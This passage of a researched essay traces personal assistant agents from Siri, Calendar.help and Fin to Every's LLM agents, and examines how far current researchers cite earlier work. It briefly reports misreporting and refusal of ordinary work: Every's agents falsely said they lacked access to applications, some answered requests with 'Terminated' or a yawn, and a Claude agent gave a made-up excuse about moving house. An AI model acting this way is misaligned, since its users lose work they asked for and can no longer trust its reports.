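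Siri came out as a free app in February 2010, and Apple bought the company behind it less than three months later. The app used 42 web services and could reserve a table, buy tickets or call a taxi. Apple's version, launched in October 2011, spoke its answers and understood several languages. But it worked with only about a dozen of Apple's own tools, and it did not regain restaurant booking until 2012.

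HuffPost attributes these losses partly to Apple's size. Services that would readily sign up with a startup needed lawyers and many meetings before making a deal with Apple. Apple also had to adapt Siri to nearly 100 countries. Cheyer gives another explanation in Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Siri Creator*. The founders had agreed with Steve Jobs that Siri would start with about 15 built-in apps and then open to outside developers, as the iPhone had done. Jobs died the day after the launch, and Apple never carried out the plan.

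Cheyer tried the open design again at a later company, Viv Labs, which Samsung bought in 2016. Outside developers could add services to Viv, and Samsung put it on half a billion devices, but Cheyer says it was not a commercial success. He blames marketing, and Weber agrees that Samsung promoted its assistant less aggressively than Apple had promoted Siri.

The founders' business plan also made it easy for Apple to shut down the original app and start again. Siri earned commissions on purchases but charged its users nothing. In Masters of Scale's *Hey Siri, who made you?*, Cheyer says that if people had paid even a dollar for the app, Apple would have had to keep it running. Siri has lasted as a way of talking to a phone, but the original assistant, which booked things across dozens of services, did not last long.

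### Calendar.help and Fin

Calendar.help, a Microsoft Research service, dealt with weak technology by having people do much of the work. A user who wanted to meet Alice copied an assistant called Cal into an email to her. Cal checked the user's calendar, sent Alice some possible times, reminded her if she didn't answer, and sent out the invitation. Alice needed no special software, so the service avoided one of the main problems with an agent that relies on other people having agents too.

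Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues (2017), in *Calendar.help*, describe three levels of handling:

- **Automation.** Software did a small task, such as working out how long the meeting should be, if it was confident enough of the answer.
- **Small human tasks.** If the software was unsure, a worker saw only what the task required, such as one email and a question about whether it concerned a new meeting.
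- **Full human handling.** If the worker couldn't answer or something unexpected happened, a scheduling expert read all the messages about the meeting and decided what to do.

The versions they tested had little automation for understanding language, so people did most of the small tasks as well. The same workers covered both human levels, in paid shifts. In the largest trial, from April to August 2016, 178 employees of a large technology company made 1,894 requests, and 1,626 of them (86%, not the 82% given in the paper) ended in a scheduled meeting. The organisers cancelled the rest, many of which were tests or came from recruiters trying to meet people who may not have wanted the job.

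Only 39% of requests never needed an expert. The table shows how much work each kind of request took. The costs assume $15 an hour, the lowest rate Cranshaw and colleagues mention for the experts in their first study.

| Requests | Share | Average work | Cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an expert | 39% | 2.6 minutes | $0.65 |
| With an expert | 61% | 19.3 minutes | $4.83 |
| All | 100% | 12.8 minutes | $3.20 |

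One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes per meeting. If that is typical, the service used about three minutes of other people's time for each minute it saved. At four minutes per meeting, it would break even only for users whose time was worth at least $48 an hour, before counting the costs of training, quiet periods during shifts and software. For requests that needed no expert, the break-even value would be under $10 an hour. Those requests were probably easier, so the difference overstates what better software could save, but it explains why the developers wanted to automate as much as possible.

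The same user thought Cal could probably save two or three hours a week. That was probably too high, because saving two hours at five minutes per meeting would take 24 meetings a week, and the busiest person in the trial arranged about 13.

Invitees caused most of the difficult cases. The most common reasons for calling in an expert were multiple or unexpected replies from the same person (32%), no time that suited everybody (27%) and no reply (26%), and a request could have more than one of these. In 14% of requests, nobody ever answered. Cranshaw and colleagues added another automatic reminder, but reminders can annoy people. One job candidate complained that Cal was too pushy, and the recruiter had to smooth things over.

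Human labour also meant that strangers handled people's correspondence. The workers signed confidentiality agreements, the experts saw calendars with the names removed, and splitting a request into small tasks limited what each worker saw. No participants raised privacy concerns, but the 1,981 people they invited hadn't chosen to use the service. Many invitees thought Cal was a real person. That was partly true, but they couldn't have known that a team of shift workers was reading their replies.

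Having people involved brought some unplanned benefits, such as when Cal told one user about a typo in her email signature. Cal also gave users an air of importance, which some enjoyed and others worried about. One user called Cal a "colleague" to avoid seeming more important than the invitees. Users generally avoided using Cal to arrange meetings with their superiors.

Cranshaw and colleagues mention x.ai, a scheduling service, as another mix of automation and human labour, but note that such companies had revealed very little about how their systems worked or how people used them. We can therefore learn little about costs from x.ai's history.

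Lessin's *The Lessons of Fin for This Generation of ‘AI Assistants’* gives more detail about a much broader service. Lessin and Andrew Kortina started Fin in 2015 to find out what an assistant would need once artificial intelligence was good enough. In the meantime, people made the decisions. If a user asked for flowers for Kara, Fin's software would help a worker find out who Kara was, where she lived, what she was allergic to and how much the user liked to spend. Other software assigned each job to a worker, supplied a "recipe" of steps for it, and recorded which florists and restaurants had done well.

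A few thousand people used Fin, mostly technology founders and investors with more money than time. They especially liked tasks that recurred automatically, such as sending their mothers flowers every month. But the company could not expand while keeping both profit margins and quality good, and it closed the assistant and sold software for managing customer service staff instead.

### Every's move to shared agents

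The media and software company Every tried something similar without the human workers. It gave each employee an agent in the office chat program, using Plus One, its own hosted version of OpenClaw. A few weeks later, the frustration the agents caused outweighed the effort they saved, according to Every (2026). They often reported having no connection to an application when they did. Some answered a request with "Terminated" or a yawning emoji. One agent posted nothing for months, then commented on a competitor's marketing.

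Some of the agents were useful. One sped up a staff writer's work, and another managed bug reports and feature requests for the company's document editor. But all of them needed constant upkeep to work as their owners wanted, and replacing OpenClaw's harness did not make them stable.

Every then decided that one assistant per employee was the wrong place to start, and redesigned Plus One around shared team agents, each with a defined job. If each agent needs an hour of attention a week, a company of twenty would spend twenty hours on personal agents but only four on four shared ones. A shared agent also doesn't have to learn twenty people's habits, and a defined job makes it easier to tell whether the agent is doing it well.

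But a shared agent that sorts bug reports is not a personal assistant agent, because it doesn't act for one user and can't easily take into account that somebody dislikes meetings before ten. It also needs an owner, because otherwise nobody may be responsible for fixing a mistake that affects the whole team. Every's experience shows that a language model and a set of connected applications were not enough to make personal agents work there. But that experience comes from one small company, which sells the product it describes, so it doesn't show that personal agents can't work.

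### Explanations for the failures

Lack of demand explains some of the commercial failures. Wildfire, a telephone assistant that appeared in 1994, got good reviews but few customers, HuffPost recalls. General Magic launched a voice assistant called Portico in 1998 and closed it within four years. At Calendar.help, 47% of participants made only one request, though some may have joined late, and ten people accounted for more than half of the meetings. Demand was strong among people such as recruiters, who arrange meetings with outsiders all day, but weak among people who only occasionally arrange one. Lack of demand is a poor explanation for why PTIME and Electric Elves didn't become lasting products, because hardly anybody outside the projects could use them.

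The technology was weak, but that can't explain the difficulties that remained when people did the work. Cranshaw and colleagues tried simple rules for finding the time of a meeting in a user's email, and these were right 39% of the time. A trained program identified exactly which of the offered times an invitee had accepted in 73% of replies. Language models remove most of this problem because they can easily interpret phrases like "any time after 4pm". Calendar.help and Fin had to pay people to read such phrases, and they still had to deal with silent invitees, unsuitable times and unhappy customers.

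Cost is a better explanation for Fin, and language models can lower it a great deal. If a model can do what Calendar.help's workers did, a request no longer needs 13 minutes of paid human attention, and the service makes sense for people whose time is worth much less than $48 an hour. Fewer strangers also have to read the messages, although the service still holds them. Some of the saving disappears if the user has to notice mistakes, as the experts did, because the company stops paying for that work but the user still has to do it.

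Poor integration hurt CALO, Siri and Every's agents in different ways. CALO's engineers had to combine the work of 27 teams into one assistant. Siri had working connections to 42 services but lost most of them for reasons that had little to do with programming. In a December 2012 test by the investment bank Piper Jaffray, Apple's Siri understood 91% of queries but answered only 77% correctly. It had therefore understood most of the queries it failed to answer correctly.

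Language models make the technical side of integration easier because they can write code for a new service or operate its website, so Cheyer's complaint that today's systems know a lot but can hardly do anything is out of date. His commercial argument holds up better. A travel company wants customers to see its brand and offers, and it may not welcome an agent that only makes a booking. A better model doesn't give businesses a reason to cooperate, whereas the original Siri brought them sales in return for a commission.

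The need for upkeep probably best explains why few research systems became lasting products. Their builders had grants to study learning or coordination, but somebody also had to repair connections, help new users and replace those who left. Calendar.help's developers had to keep studying the requests that went wrong and designing procedures for them. For example, they added a step that asked for phone numbers after noticing how often experts had to request them by email. Language models can follow many procedures that nobody has written down, which should reduce this work. Every's experience suggests other upkeep takes its place, such as finding out why an agent denies having access to a document.

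Lessin adds another cause, which is that customers blame whoever they gave the job to. If a florist's van breaks down, they blame the assistant that chose the florist. Someone who delegates ten jobs a week to a service that fails 1% of the time will see about five failures a year. Lessin also found that customers regularly believed they could have done a job faster and better themselves, even when they plainly couldn't have.

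Failures cost more as the jobs get more useful. Suppose a company charges $3 for each job its assistant does and fully compensates customers for the 1% of jobs that fail. Compensation would average 40 cents on a $40 dinner order, which the fee covers, but $6 on a $600 hotel booking, which it doesn't. A 10% commission on the hotel would bring in $60 and easily cover the losses, but it would also give the company a reason to favor expensive hotels. The company could instead refuse expensive jobs, but then the assistant wouldn't be very useful.

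Language models can reduce the assistant's own mistakes, but they can't prevent outside failures, such as the florist's van breaking down. A software company can avoid paying for failures by leaving the loss with the user, as an ordinary calendar program does when somebody enters the wrong date. The user then bears the loss even when the agent did the job alone, and has to decide whether the time saved is worth it. Lessin doubts that customers would stay for long. A human assistant who makes mistakes is hard to replace because they carry so much knowledge of their employer in their head, while a customer could quickly take a file of preferences to a competitor.

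## How much today's developers know of the earlier work

Nobody can use Electric Elves or PTIME any more, so today's developers can learn what their builders found only from papers, textbooks and other people. Some of the early mistakes have recurred in language-model agents. The developers of these agents may have known the earlier results and seen no use for them, or may never have heard of them.

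### Telling inheritance from rediscovery

A new agent can resemble an earlier one even if its developers didn't know of the earlier work. When a user leaves a question unanswered, an agent can only wait, decide alone, ask somebody else or give up, so two unconnected teams will often choose the same option. They may also have drawn on a common source. Milewski and Lewis based their account of delegation on research about human managers, and a designer who has managed people could reach similar conclusions without reading that account.

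Shared authors are better evidence, because someone who worked on both an early assistant and a later one gave the later team access to the old lessons, though the team may not have used them. A citation shows that the citing authors knew of the earlier work, or at least of its title. The most convincing evidence is a statement from developers that they made a particular design choice because of an earlier result.

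A few projects built directly on earlier work. The Electric Elves team started from CAP's decision trees. Gumbo, the assistant that watches its user's screen, uses an adapted version of Horvitz's expected-utility rule. CalBench measures privacy loss with a framework that Maheswaran and colleagues built for older scheduling agents.

Rediscovery is harder to establish, because developers who cite no earlier work may have forgotten where they got an idea. The best evidence is their own account of how they came to it. Claude Code's 60-second limit on waiting for an answer was probably a rediscovery of Friday's five-minute limit. Thariq, who added the 60-second limit, attributed it to users' complaints, which suggests that the team was responding to a problem it had seen for itself.

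The case of Mittal and colleagues is less clear. They recommend help with supervision before, during and after a task, which is how Milewski and Lewis divided up a user's controls in 1997. Mittal and colleagues cite the 1997 article, so they evidently knew of it, but nothing shows that their recommendations came from it. They cite it in their background section, as one of four works on sharing tasks between people and computers, and the research they cite for the recommendations is recent. Before, during and after is also the obvious way to divide up any job.

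### Lines of descent

Several early researchers still work on the subject. Daniel Weld, who with Etzioni argued in 1994 that software should refuse harmful orders, co-wrote the paper on Cocoa (2026), a system in which a person and an agent plan and carry out a task together. Mittal and colleagues cite the paper for the value of showing users an agent's plan before work starts. Weld's 1994 planner also completed a plan before acting on it, but it checked the plan automatically against fixed constraints instead of involving a person. The shared author makes some influence on Cocoa plausible, though the methods are quite different.

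Weld and Horvitz both co-authored a 2019 paper on how people's mental models of an AI system affect the work they do with it. He et al. cite that paper but none of the earlier work by either researcher. Three of five recent papers on delegation and personalisation cite work that Weld co-authored, all of it published in 2019 or later, so their readers would have to look elsewhere for the 1994 argument.

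Horvitz has also contributed to recent research on communication between people and language-model agents. In 2025, Microsoft, where Horvitz built LookOut, released Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that works with its user on web tasks. Developers can more easily come across an old idea from their own company, but a shared employer is weaker evidence that they knew of it than a shared author. Similarities between the two systems would count as inheritance only if a citation or a stated reason supported the connection.

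Dizon and colleagues' test website opened the affected page after the assistant changed something. They base this decision on established principles of interface feedback, citing a textbook by Shneiderman and Catherine Plaisant and a book by Don Norman. Immediate feedback was part of Shneiderman's original description of direct manipulation, the approach he defended against Maes in their 1997 debate, and it now helps people check an agent's work.

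### Four early works in five reference lists

Reference lists allow a more systematic check. Four publications cover different parts of the early work: Maes's 1994 article on agents, Milewski and Lewis's 1997 article on delegation, Horvitz's 1999 paper on mixed initiative, and the 2002 article by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe on transfers of control in Electric Elves. The table shows which of the four are cited in five recent papers. One of the five, Gu's *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (2026), proposes a way to choose which model should do a job and when to have its work checked.

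| Recent paper | References | Maes | Milewski and Lewis | Horvitz | Scerri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | 77 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gu | 28 | No | No | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues | 110 | No | No | No | No |
| Dizon and colleagues | 30 | No | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues, on personalised agents | 270 | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 515 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

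That makes four citations out of a possible 20, three of them from one team. The sample is small and hand-picked, and the papers are not independent, since Dizon and colleagues cite two of the others. Even in a random sample of five, two papers citing Horvitz would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 5% and 85%. It is also unclear how many citations to expect. Most conference papers from 1999 are no longer used, so two mentions in five new papers is a respectable result for one of them. The figures suggest patchy knowledge of the early work more than general neglect.

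Counting citations also gives a passing mention the same weight as a detailed discussion. Gu cites Horvitz as one of five works in a sentence about deciding which agent to rely on and when to step in, and doesn't discuss the paper further. Gu's method uses records in which people compared the answers of two models. It sorts requests into 30 types and calculates, for each type, how often each model won and how often the judges declared a tie. It then gives each new request to the model with the best record on that type. If the tie rate is above a threshold, the system takes extra care, for instance by asking the user a clarifying question or having a second model check the work.

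Horvitz would have derived that threshold from the burden of a needless question and the harm of a wrong action. Gu's procedure uses neither, so a request to delete files and a request to summarise them would be treated the same if their types had the same tie rate. Gu treats the tie rate as a sign of risk rather than a measure of difficulty, though a tie may also mean that both models answered well. The design is closer to the fixed thresholds that Horvitz was trying to improve on. One of the works Gu cites on the drawbacks of remote collaboration is Gu's own article on pain recognition, so a citation in this paper is weak evidence of influence.

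Conversely, authors can inherit ideas without citing any of the four works. Dizon and colleagues cite none of them, yet they borrowed from Shneiderman and explained why. They also cite Gu, who cites Horvitz. Authors can pick up terms this way too. The survey by Xu and colleagues cites a 2025 data-cleaning tool described in its title as "mixed-initiative", but not Horvitz's paper.

He and colleagues, Dizon and colleagues, and Gu all cite a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See on trust in automation. Fewer teams cite any one of the four early works on assistants. These researchers do read older work, but they get their ideas about trust from the study of automation in general. Much of that research concerns trained operators whose job is to watch a machine. The user of a personal assistant agent has other work to do, and Milewski and Lewis were writing about the effort that delegation adds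 to that work. On delegation, three of the five teams draw on a 2019 framework by Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan, which explains people's willingness to hand a task to AI by their motivation, the task's difficulty and risk, and their trust.

The survey by Xu and colleagues has the longest reference list, but only three of its dated references are from before 2010, and they concern two ways of scoring machine-written text and one way of ranking search results. The open problems it lists include telling passing preferences from lasting ones and avoiding overconfidence when an agent has little evidence about a user. Kozierok and Maes had worked on both in 1992. Their confidence formula needs a fixed set of features, so it wouldn't work unchanged on a store of free text. But reducing an agent's confidence when it finds few relevant memories is still a sensible place to start, and Xu and colleagues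 could have presented it as something to improve on.

### The dispute over neglect

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) write from the perspective of multi-agent systems research, which has studied how independent programs can cooperate, compete and communicate since the 1980s. They argue more broadly that researchers who now combine several language models have adopted this field's vocabulary without its principles, and risk spending years on problems it has already dealt with. Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum have raised a similar complaint about agentic AI.

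Researchers in the older field expect an intelligent agent to respond to its surroundings, take initiative and deal with other agents, which includes working out their goals and negotiating with them. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models can do the first two, but doubt their ability to deal with other agents, because developers mostly train each model alone to answer a user. They cite a survey in which 37% of the failures in systems of several language models came from misunderstandings or poor coordination between agents. This shows that coordination is difficult, but not that the older methods would have prevented those failures.

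Their point about timing is easier to apply to a personal assistant. In most current systems, agents take turns in a fixed order or work side by side without affecting one another. Independent agents interfere with each other. For example, one may still be processing some data when another sends more. The usual solutions are to store the new data or tell the sender to wait. Suppose an assistant offers Thursday at three to two clients, and both accept within a minute. If it handles each reply in a separate conversation, it may confirm both. A program that reserves the slot before offering it will avoid this, even if its language model is weak.

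La Malfa and colleagues also object to agents communicating in ordinary language, which they consider ambiguous and inefficient. They prefer structured languages such as KQML, from the 1990s, which gave agents a standard form for their messages. An older scheduling program succeeded in CalBench, which gives their view some support, but only for groups whose members all use compatible software.

Some of their evidence is more about what developers do than what they know. They classified about 110 articles from 2023 to 2025 and found that most placed the agents in simplified environments, usually made of text and assumed to behave predictably. Language models don't behave that predictably, so a safety procedure that depends on a model's response may fail even if everything else in the environment works as planned. This is a serious objection to the experiments, but the experimenters may have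 read the older literature and decided to simplify anyway.

La Malfa and colleagues say that the agent frameworks of large companies cite only machine-learning research. They point to pages by Anthropic and OpenAI on building agents and to a white paper on the data-science site Kaggle. If they are right, programmers won't learn about the older field from these guides. But a how-to guide has less reason to cite earlier work than a research paper has, so the missing citations are weaker evidence of ignorance than a gap in a survey with 270 references.

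Michael Wooldridge co-wrote both the paper and a 1995 article on the theory and practice of intelligent agents, which Mittal and colleagues still cite. So the accusation comes from people who know the older results well and would naturally like others to use them.

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) responds to the accusation. La Malfa and colleagues want developers to build social ability into agents, but the reply argues that researchers also need to study how groups of existing models behave. A model's behaviour in each encounter depends on what it absorbed in training as well as on the situation. The Claude agent in Project Deal that apologised for being busy with a house move fits this description, because nobody had designed it to say that. The reply treats training models together as one design choice among several, and argues that researchers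 would still have to find out how influence and information spread through the group. It presents its approach as an extension of the classical theory, so the two papers disagree more about what to study next than about whether the older work has value.

Some people work with both literatures. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares language-model agents with classic multi-agent systems, and its references include a work on the languages and platforms of older software agents as well as current frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT.

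A more practical objection is that the old methods depended on closed lists of actions. Mittal and colleagues cite three of the four early works and then explain that older agents had fixed sets of actions and predefined workflows, while a language-model agent interprets a vague request and decides much more about how to carry it out. This is a good reason not to reuse Friday's planner, which needed a complete list of the possible states of a meeting, because nobody could write such a list for a request like "sort out my trip to Lisbon".

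Some of the earlier results never depended on a fixed list of actions, so the lack of one in today's agents is a poor reason to ignore them. Horvitz's thresholds need a probability and estimates of benefit and harm, whatever the action is. CalBench found that Maheswaran and colleagues' measure of privacy works on messages in plain English. Checking an agent's work still takes effort when the agent has more freedom, and probably takes more.

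Others think the early work came too soon. Steven Sinofsky said much the same about the Office Assistant. If they are right, some of the old work should be getting more useful, just as Horvitz's rule became more useful to Gumbo's developers once a language model could supply the numbers.

### Why researchers lose track of earlier work

Separate conferences are part of the explanation. The survey by Xu and colleagues draws largely on research in machine learning and language processing, and researchers in those fields would have little occasion to come across a study of calendar assistants. La Malfa and colleagues directed their complaint to the people concerned by publishing it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But separate conferences don't explain why He and colleagues didn't cite Horvitz's mixed-initiative paper. They presented their experiment at CHI, the main conference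 on human-computer interaction, where Horvitz had presented his paper 26 years earlier. The team that cites the most early work did its research at Microsoft, where Horvitz wrote that paper. Researchers there may be more likely to know the company's own earlier work, though one team is too few to tell.

The change of method probably matters more. The three old references in the survey of personalised agents are there because people still use those techniques to test language models or search the models' memories. A researcher who wants to improve an agent's memory can't do much with a decision tree from 1994. The paper that describes the tree also reports what its builders learned about new semesters and changing habits, but a researcher looking for a technique has little reason to read that far.

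Most of the early projects also ended without a memorable product. To introduce the idea of a virtual assistant, He and colleagues use Siri as their example and cite a 2018 paper on Cortana, Siri, Alexa and Google Home. Siri's origins in CALO don't help much, because Siri's founders left behind most of the office work. Someone who traced today's agents back to the first voice assistants would find plenty about spoken commands and very little about what an agent should do when its user can't be reached.

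Changes in vocabulary make the older work hard to find even for people who look for it. Mittal and colleagues searched for research on each of their 23 types of failure. For three types they found no settled name. For example, researchers call the problem of agents that keep running without making progress an "infinite agentic loop", a "semantic livelock" or "agent loops". For nine others, the closest established term came from outside research on AI agents, such as "mode error" from aviation and "scope creep" from project management. The Friday agent that kept postponing one meeting is an early example of an agent loop. Scerri and colleagues described it as a problem of adjustable autonomy, so a search for any of the newer names would probably miss it.

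The same search turned up 214 papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar items, but only 20 dealt with agents doing delegated work. Overconfidence was the best-covered failure, with 23 items, but none of them concerned delegated agents. LookOut's formula depended on the agent's own confidence. Mittal and colleagues warn that their search almost certainly missed some work, and older studies with unfamiliar names are among the easiest to miss.
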